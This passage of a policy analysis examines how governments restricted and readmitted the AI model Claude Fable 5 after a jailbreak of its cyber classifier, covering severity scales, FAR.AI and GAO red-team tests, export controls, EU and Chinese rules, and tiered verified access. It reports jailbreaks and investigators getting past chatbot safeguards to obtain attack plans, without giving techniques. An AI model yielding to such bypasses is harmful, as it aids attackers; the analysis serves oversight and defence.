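Officials took the bypass as a sign that worse ones were close, which could be a reason to act even if the bypass itself was harmless. A doctor reasons the same way about a harmless symptom that sometimes precedes a serious illness. Her concern should depend on how often healthy people also have the symptom.

Suppose officials thought on 9 June that there was a 10% chance of someone finding a universal jailbreak by the autumn. Anthropic maintains that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. Say that people find one in 95% of the models that later suffer a universal jailbreak and in 90% of the others. By Bayes' rule, news of a narrow jailbreak then raises the chance from 10% to

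(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%.

That would hardly justify a recall. But Amazon's researchers found the bypass in only a few days, after other testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards. If a bypass that early turns up in 60% of the models whose safeguards later fail and in only 20% of the rest, the same calculation gives a 25% chance that this model's safeguards will fail. (All these percentages are invented.) So the speed of the discovery could reasonably have alarmed officials, even though they should have expected a narrow bypass to exist. Settling the matter would require records of how soon narrow bypasses appeared in earlier models and what happened to those models afterwards.

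Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in its mildest group, for those that reach only the safety margin. On this reading, the margin worked as intended in June, because someone got past the classifier and still found nothing dangerous, and Anthropic learned of the weakness before it led to harm.

Closing the gap restored that protection, which has some value even if the behaviour in the gap was harmless. But a developer who responds to every intrusion by blocking more will keep extending the filter into ordinary work. Anthropic can also get warnings without blocking anyone. It opened a programme on HackerOne, where researchers report security problems, for people who think they have found a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5.

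### Rating the Amazon bypass

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak was serious. Anthropic proposed four criteria on 30 June but no rule for combining them. Its fuller draft, published after Fable 5 returned, combines them into the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

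Raters start with *capability gain*, which compares the jailbreak with existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if someone misused it. A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers scores lower, since the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the right ones. If the score is zero, raters assign CJS-0 and stop. Otherwise they add the scores for breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, and convert the total into a level.

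Anthropic did not include the Amazon case in the main text of the draft, but the public evidence is enough for a rough attempt:

| Criterion | Evidence on the Amazon bypass | Plausible score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker public models could do the same work | Zero |
| Breadth | Several flaws, but one kind of task | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Ordinary requests, then several manual steps | Middling |
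| Discoverability | Defenders make similar requests every day, and the press has described them | High |

Because the first row is zero, the bypass is a CJS-0 and the other rows don't count. But if a rater decided that Fable 5 had found the flaws more reliably than Kimi K2.7 would, and gave just one point for capability gain, the other rows would count and the high discoverability score would raise the rating. The whole outcome therefore depends on Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models.

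The draft has no criterion for the officials' main worry, that a small bypass may lead to a larger one. Raters can raise the level for other reasons, for example if a developer has no quick way to fix the problem or if several open findings are worse in combination, but they can never lower it. The draft doesn't specify whether they may also raise a finding that stopped at zero.

Ratings also change over time, as Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, under the draft's assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible, but the severity rating of a jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore falls whenever another company releases a strong model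 with weak guardrails.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since produced a similar scheme. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores almost the same four criteria from zero to three. A three for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. Capability gain again limits the final rating, so the Amazon bypass would also be at the bottom of this scale. A company should still deal with a jailbreak rated zero, but its normal policies and security ratings are enough for that.

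According to the article, the two documents are strikingly similar, but it is unconfirmed whether one developed from the other. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The industry still has no agreed standard, and the draft framework would probably have rated the June bypass as negligible.

### How well guardrails hold up in outside tests

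The best independent evidence on Fable 5 comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. In July 2026 it attacked four leading models with combinations of more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance against each model, on subjects ranging from biological weapons to hacking (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

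| Model | Random attacks that worked | Expert-guided attacks that worked | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Guardrails can make a large difference. About 30% of the attacks on Grok worked, while none of the 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 did. If we treat those 1,500 attacks as independent trials, the result suggests that fewer than about 0.2% of attacks of this kind would succeed. Expertise also matters. On Grok, expert-guided attacks worked 77% of the time, compared with about 6% for random ones.

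The test doesn't show how much safety the July classifier added, because FAR.AI's announcement gives no separate score for the June version of Fable 5, which might also have scored zero. The test also covers only known techniques, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same perfect score of zero as Fable 5, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

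The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Fable 5 before the launch, but Anthropic summarised all its testers' results together, so readers can't tell from the summary how much effort the institute put in or how close it came to finding a universal jailbreak.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got less favorable results. In spring 2026 its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four supplied usable information in under 12 hours, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques, which GAO did not publish.

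GAO checked the plans with experts, research and site visits and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports some flaws, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. The investigators also had to assemble the plans themselves, using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers, according to MeriTalk.

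Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift because it had no comparison group working without AI. The company made the same argument about Amazon's bypass, and here the argument is strong. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new. It claimed that the chatbots could turn that information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months, but told Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Saving weeks would be real uplift, and GAO could have tested for it by giving the same task to investigators who had only a search engine.

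GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had other limits. GAO ran too few trials for statistical significance, tested the products at only one point in time, and could not compare platforms that faced different scenarios. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* dates the test to May, before Fable 5 launched, so GAO tested an earlier Claude model. The scenarios also involved physical attacks, while the July classifier screens for hacking.

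All four companies replied that they had improved their products since then. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Google also pointed to its rules against dangerous uses. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had improved every layer of its system and that the paid US accounts GAO used were lower-risk than free or foreign ones.

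OpenAI's reply bears most directly on block rates. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the company reviewed 325 responses from the tests and found that three fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, ChatGPT responded acceptably more than 99% of the time by OpenAI's standards, and GAO still got what it sought. OpenAI also said its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the requests that led to the three bad answers, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

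FAR.AI's and GAO's results can be reconciled because their tests differed. GAO tested older models and needed only one usable plan from each platform, which a patient person can pursue by repeatedly rephrasing the request. FAR.AI looked for a reusable attack that worked on most requests in a subject area. A model could score zero on FAR.AI's test and still produce a usable plan for someone who spends 12 hours on a single goal.

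GAO noted that the US standards agency NIST and others had concluded that nobody can fully secure an AI system. The disagreement is about how much safer AI products can become without getting worse. After testing three chatbots in late 2025, analysts at the Center for Internet Security judged, with moderate confidence, that models were unlikely to become much safer while staying fully useful to legitimate users (*An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning*, 2026). Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than Fable 5.1 with equally robust guardrails. This is evidence against the analysts' judgment, but it still needs outside confirmation.

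### Where blocked users go

FAR.AI argues that when Fable 5 refuses attackers, they will switch to another model. By its prices, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 might cost them less than $60. FAR.AI didn't measure how many people switch, but hackers already use open models such as DeepSeek's, which is at least some evidence of demand.

A criminal who has to switch models loses nothing if he only wants to find the flaws in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7 can find them. He may lose a lot if he wants to build new attacks. Mythos 5 is far better at this than Opus 4.8, and a filter that limits him to a model of Opus 4.8's ability removes most of that advantage. But Anthropic's classifiers already covered exploit development when Fable 5 launched in June, so most of this protection was in place before the tightening.

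Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. If she is right, even this benefit is temporary, though a delay still helps if defenders use it to repair their systems. Moonshot's decision to curb the hacking skills of its latest open model could lengthen the delay a little, at least until someone retrains the model to restore those skills.

Block rates also don't measure the monitoring lost when a criminal switches to an open model. When he uses Fable 5, Anthropic can notice a pattern across his requests, close his account and study how he got past the filter. If he runs an open model on his own computers, no company sees his requests. Monitoring can fail, though. In GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, and two removed parts of the chat histories, possibly by mistake.

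Honest users switch too, and may do so more readily, because they have deadlines and no reason to spend hours getting past a filter. A defender who moves to an equally good model loses only the time it takes to switch, but one who moves to a weaker model may miss a flaw in her employer's software that Fable 5 would have found, leaving it open to an attacker with a different tool.

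## What conditions do governments set before a restricted model can return?

Fable 5 returned after private talks, and Mint called the agreed terms "largely a mystery". A government's legal powers determine what it can ask for in such talks. Some powers control who may receive a model, while others let an authority demand changes to the model or the product around it.

### Export controls on a single company

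The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends a sensitive item abroad or shares it with a foreigner. The department normally does this by publishing a list of controlled items, but it can also send a notice to a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June.

Under the regulation that the four members of Congress cited, the department must find an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in a country such as China or Russia will use the item. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, described the administration's concern in almost the same words. The notice takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to publish it, invite comments or set an end date. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

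Export controls can block a model's release, but they are poorly suited to improving the model. The department can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, but export law gives it no direct power to order a company to retrain a classifier. Anthropic built a classifier because it wanted the controls lifted, so the conditions depended on what the two sides could agree on.

Tighter guardrails also fit the legal reason for the restriction rather loosely. Export law is about who receives an item, but a filter applies the same limits to a foreign intelligence officer and an American web developer, so it reduces what the officer can get only by reducing what everyone else can get.

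### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an order on testing AI models ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the full text. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it and so count as "covered frontier models".
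2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. But as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, developers cannot opt out of the first step, because the NSA can assess a model without their agreement. The NSA shares the result only "as appropriate". An alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the scheme as voluntary in form but also as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

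The order contains no pass mark and no procedure for a model that worries the testers. It also does not specify whether the NSA should test models with their guardrails on. If the NSA tests with guardrails off, a stricter classifier can never bring a model back below the threshold. If it tests with them on, Fable 5 could fall below the threshold while Mythos 5 stays above it.

A White House official said the agencies had met the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and Forlini (2026) in Fortune both reported on 4 August that the White House had presented the framework to selected companies that day and had no plans to publish it.

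Most public information about those meetings comes from people who were briefed on them and spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and fewer employees could use it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That would make the guardrails easier to judge, since an early version may lack the ones customers will face.

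The companies at the meeting had commented on a draft of the framework, but the White House didn't let them scan or photograph the final document, so they were mostly working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 9 September. The final copy had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. The framework was still unpublished the next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

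The scheme also has gaps in coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warned that it could miss risks if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. The scheme also excludes open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A criminal can turn to models like these when Fable 5 refuses to help.

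In September the administration moved further towards self-regulation when six companies signed a voluntary one-page accord. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) presents this as a turn away from the government scrutiny that the June order set up. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee.

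The accord now has dated milestones, but none of them covers how a withdrawn model can return to the market. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by the same day (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

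### The EU AI Act

The European Union has more direct power over the models themselves. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".

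The Commission could start a case by requesting documents. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Act's scientific panel has raised an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model through an API or by looking at the source code. It can then open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers suitable measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A company that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

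The binding commitments resemble Anthropic's settlement in June, since a company could offer a stricter classifier and get its product back. But the procedure protects the company more. The company must be told the reasons for the decision and how to challenge it, and unless the matter is urgent, it gets at least ten working days to respond before the decision is made.

Cooley's law firm note *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American threshold with the public criteria in the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which a company can calculate before training. But this threshold only determines which models come under the stricter rules. Article 93 has no equivalent number for when a recalled model is safe enough to return, so the Commission would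 still have to decide that case by case.

These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5's return.

### China's draft export ban

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice by the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November, and on 17 November Ding and Anderson still described the plan as a draft. But one part has been in force since 16 October, requiring companies to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of them.

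The draft would put AI that generates and mutates malicious code on the catalogue's prohibited list and AI that helps find vulnerabilities on its restricted list, according to MOFCOM's published answers to questions, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A company could export technology on the restricted list with a licence. Anthropic draws roughly the same line between building attacks and finding flaws in its rules for Fable 5.1. The draft would also prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

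Large models would need a licence if they passed any one of three thresholds, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines:

- *Training computation of at least 10²⁶ operations.* No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
- *At least two trillion parameters.* Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3. A developer can choose the number of parameters, so it could design a model to stay just below the line.
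- *A place in the world's top ten.* The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, usage or something else. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and the existing ones often disagree.

The Chinese draft would restrict users much less than the American order did. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreign customers use it through an app or website would not. A programmer in Paris could therefore keep using Kimi K3 online, whereas the June order treated the same programmer's use of Fable 5 as an export from the United States.

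These rules apply when the technology itself leaves China, so a filter on Moonshot's website would make no difference. Several Chinese developers have instead reduced the hacking skills in their models' weights, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the ministry. In its answers, the ministry doesn't explain when a general-purpose model that can write malicious code becomes a prohibited technology. It does promise nearly automatic licences for open-source AI and exempts technology that is already public.

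China doesn't allow developers to export prohibited technologies under any conditions. For restricted technologies, China's export catalogue doesn't describe how officials review applications, as the think tank CSET notes in the introduction to its translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Other Chinese laws cover the review process.

### How restricted products came back

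Governments had forced changes to AI products before Fable 5. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, objecting to the use of personal data for training and the lack of age checks. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to Italian users. In April the Garante published its conditions. OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain how it used data, let people object to that use and have false information about them corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a proper age-verification system. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

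In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI limited image generation and blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month, and Indonesia restored it on 1 February on condition that the violations did not recur.

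The government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, before any incident involving the model. OpenAI launched it on 26 June for about 20 customers whom the administration had approved, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said that the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. The company complied but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The restriction was only a request, because the testing framework under the June order didn't exist yet, but the same government had effectively shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier. OpenAI made the model generally available in July.

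| Case | What the authority restricted | What changed before the return | Did the model become less capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Use of Italians' personal data | Privacy notices, ways to object, age checks | No |
| Grok in Southeast Asia, 2026 | Access to the chatbot | Limits on generating and editing images | Delivered capability fell; no known change to the underlying model |
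| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Supply to foreigners | A stricter safety classifier | Delivered capability fell; no known change to the underlying model |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Supply to foreigners | A list of approved organisations | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Launch to the general public | Access widened in stages | No known change |

There is no evidence in any of these cases that the authority made a company remove a skill from the model itself. The Chinese developers did try to remove one, but nobody had yet taken their models off the market.

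ChatGPT returned after four weeks, Grok after at most three and Fable 5 after nearly three. A company can rewrite a privacy notice or train a classifier in that time, but it can't retrain a frontier model on filtered data. An authority that wants to reduce a model's underlying capability would have to keep it off the market for much longer or act before training begins.

The Italian conditions were the easiest to check, because anyone could open the website and see whether it asked for the user's age. One official described the aim for Fable 5 as making the model harder to jailbreak. That aim has no obvious end point, because a developer can always make a model a little harder to jailbreak, usually by blocking more.

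### What a workable condition would contain

Suppose the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic these terms in June 2026:

> Fable 5 may return when its guardrails block at least 99% of new variations on Amazon's technique and interrupt no more than 2% of sessions in which programmers debug their own code. The department will test this within ten working days of a request. The terms expire after six months unless the department renews them and gives its reasons.

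The numbers are only examples, but terms like these would have given both sides something to work towards.

Anthropic needs to know what counts as success, and the threshold for a model's return has to measure something that guardrails can change, which is what users can get from the model. China's limit of two trillion parameters and the EU's limit on training computation can help decide which models deserve attention, but they can't serve as conditions for return because adding a filter doesn't change either number.

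A severity scale for jailbreaks could help governments set these conditions. For instance, they could require a company to fix every jailbreak above a certain level. The drafts published so far would have rated the Amazon bypass at or near the bottom, so under such a rule Fable 5 might never have gone offline.

A block rate means little without the number of attempts. If a tester makes 50 independent attempts and the filter stops them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them blocked. If one gets through, the tester needs about 475 in total.

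The attempts should also be new to the developer. The department can keep them secret and still publish how it produces and scores them. A second laboratory could then run the same kind of test and see whether it gets a similar result.

None of the published terms in the cases above limits false positives, which are messages blocked by mistake. Only such a limit would rule out a classifier that stops Amazon's technique 100% of the time by blocking every message that contains computer code.

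Such a limit has to apply to the users the filter is likely to affect, not to the average user. A tester could collect 1,000 real debugging sessions, with the users' permission, and count the interruptions. Ten interruptions would be good evidence that the true rate is below 2%. Given its July results on diagnosing faults, Fable 5 might well have failed this test.

EU law comes closest to requiring something similar. The Commission's measures must be proportionate, so a company could argue in court that a demand for stricter blocking does more harm than good. But it would have to provide its own evidence of what users lose.

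A company needs to know its own deadline and how long the authority will take. The June executive order limits the government's access to 30 days, but the letter to Anthropic set no limit, and the company could only wait. The Garante handled this well by asking for the simple changes within weeks and allowing ChatGPT to return before the age-verification system was ready. A comparable arrangement for Fable 5 would have been to accept a crude filter first and set a date for a more precise one.

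A guardrail can become pointless once a freely available model can do what it blocks, which is a reason to set a review date. Lutnick's letter lets the department reimpose controls if circumstances change, but the reported passages don't require it to relax them if the risk falls. China's ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from its list but gives no date. In the EU, a company whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, which puts the burden on the company but guarantees a way to raise the question.

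### The case for discretion

Fixed rules take time to write, and companies can react in the meantime. ChinaTalk points out that China's draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to release large models before the final version takes effect. Until then, the registration requirement lets the ministry watch what leaves the country but doesn't stop any of it. The Commerce Department avoided this problem in June by writing to one company and restricting its models the same afternoon.

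A detailed rule can also miss a danger that nobody has thought of. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release. If the developer can't list the risks in advance, a government that can act only on a fixed list will sometimes act too late.

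Officials also have reasons for secrecy. A published list of test attacks would help attackers, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding details of models and cyber threats could become targets. Developers could also game a published threshold, for example by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters.

These are good reasons to keep the test attacks secret and to have an emergency power, but weaker reasons to hide the whole procedure. A company that knows it must block 99% of a set of unseen attacks can't easily game the test, because the most direct way to pass is to build a better guardrail. An emergency order could also expire after, say, 30 days unless the government stated its grounds. The government could then still act quickly without leaving the company waiting indefinitely for an explanation.

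### The case against it

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected in O'Brien's report that officials were deciding "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". She described the approach as "No law. No process. No oversight." The White House's framework supports her objection in part. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that were not briefed face a complicated choice about whether to join a scheme whose terms they can't read. A small developer is in a worse position than OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, could discuss the release of GPT-5.6 with Lutnick in person.

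Government discretion also encourages companies to block too much. A source told Axios that the US framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company in that position doesn't know how much blocking is enough, and one embarrassing bypass can take its best product off the market. Officials are unlikely to punish it for frustrating a few thousand programmers, so the cautious choice is to set the filter stricter than the government would have asked for.

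Chinese developers cut back their models' hacking skills before the export ban was final, which is some evidence that a draft rule can change products. Ding and Anderson link the cutbacks to the ban, and also mention other signals from Beijing, including new safety standards that the country's economic planners said in November they were speeding up. The developers may have had their own reasons, such as not wanting to be known for a model that criminals favour. But if a draft is enough to change products, officials can influence what users get without having to defend a final rule.

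The last objection is that companies have little chance to appeal. Christopher Koopman, who runs the pro-technology Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA labels models "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The executive order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. Anthropic would therefore have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments or on a claim that the department had exceeded its powers.

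Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows what a court can do when the Administrative Procedure Act applies. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the company sued on 9 March over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In one of its two cases, a judge temporarily blocked the label after 17 days and struck it down permanently in August, partly because the Pentagon had violated the Act. Anthropic lost the other case in September, so the Pentagon can still remove its products from military systems.

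Seventeen days is fast for a court, but Fable 5 was offline for only nineteen. Even if Anthropic had sued over the export order on the first day and won just as quickly, it would have gained only about two days, and the lawsuit could have harmed the talks that brought the model back. For a restriction this short, an appeal would be useful only if it were decided within days by a reviewer allowed to see the classified evidence.

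## Can verified users be given the full model while everyone else gets a weaker one?

Stricter filters most hurt people whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Trusted access is meant to help them by relaxing some guardrails for verified users while keeping the ordinary filter for everyone else.

In return, the user usually gives up some privacy. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for AI in biology, borrows its design from the rules banks follow against money laundering. A bank checks customers' identities when they open accounts and then watches for suspicious payments. Both steps are needed because someone who passes the identity check may drift into misuse later, and monitoring can't establish who was responsible if the accounts are anonymous.

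### How verification changes the trade-off

Suppose users send a million harmless requests, 50,000 of them from security professionals. A loose filter blocks 10% of the professionals' requests and 0.5% of everyone else's. A strict filter blocks 80% and 1%. The developer then verifies enough professionals to exempt three quarters of their requests. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Harmless requests blocked | Loose filter | Strict filter | Extra blocks from strictness |
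|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exempt | 9,750 | 49,500 | 39,750 |
| Most professionals exempt | 6,000 | 19,500 | 13,500 |

Verification reduces the performance lost to the strict filter by about two thirds, so a developer that couldn't justify the filter before may now be able to. This hurts professionals who remain unverified, because the filter still blocks 80% of their requests and the developer has less reason to loosen it once its biggest customers have stopped complaining.

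The gain also depends on keeping criminals out of the approved group. Suppose there are also 100 harmful requests, and the loose filter misses one while the strict filter misses almost none. If one of the 100 comes from an approved account with no filter, the strict filter loses its whole advantage over the loose one.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing started in April 2026 with about 50 organisations using Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including hospitals and energy companies, and required them to meet security standards before getting access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). FinanzNachrichten's *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) names Samsung, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,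 among the new members. A week later members could upgrade to Mythos 5. The export order then cut them off, and only US organisations on an approved list regained access on 26 June.

Partners reportedly found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. The partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high.

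This is good evidence that the partners found a lot of flaws, but the totals don't show how many of them required Mythos. Anthropic showed in June that weaker models could find everything in Amazon's report, and nobody has published the same comparison for Glasswing. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular warned in June that companies unable to keep up would end up with a "giant backlog full of good intentions". Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, or about one for every 14 or 15 flaws, although one patch can fix several.

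### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the guardrails on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October it merged the two, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The help page for the merged scheme, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
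|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

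Individual applicants show government photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details. For Red Team Access, organisations must run background checks on their staff, control the devices staff use, and supply evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for the Specialized tier. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without new approval for the models they already use.

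Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the models for its clients must apply again for each service, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic logs members' use to look for abuse. It forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

All three tiers include the Mythos models. A *bug bounty hunter*, who earns rewards by reporting flaws in companies' products, can therefore use the same underlying model as a team that tests power grids, but with more guardrails.

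To check that the tiers worked, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten simulated cyber operations with several stages each. The model made five attempts at each operation under each setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

- Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
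- Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34.

The last result is 68%, practically the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for Opus 5.5 with no safeguards. For this kind of work, the guardrail setting matters far more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2, a newer model, scores 76.3% on the test, less than 9 points above Opus 5.5 with no safeguards.

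The test measures attacks, which Defense Access is supposed to block. It doesn't show how often that tier interrupts someone cleaning up after a break-in, and Anthropic warns members that they may still be blocked by mistake. The four successes show that the tier also lets a few attacks through. If a thief with a stolen Defense account had the same 8% chance at each of ten independent attempts, he would succeed at least once 57% of the time. But he would also leave about nine blocked attempts in Anthropic's records, which is a good reason to combine verification with monitoring.

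### Daybreak and the two versions of GPT-6 Astra

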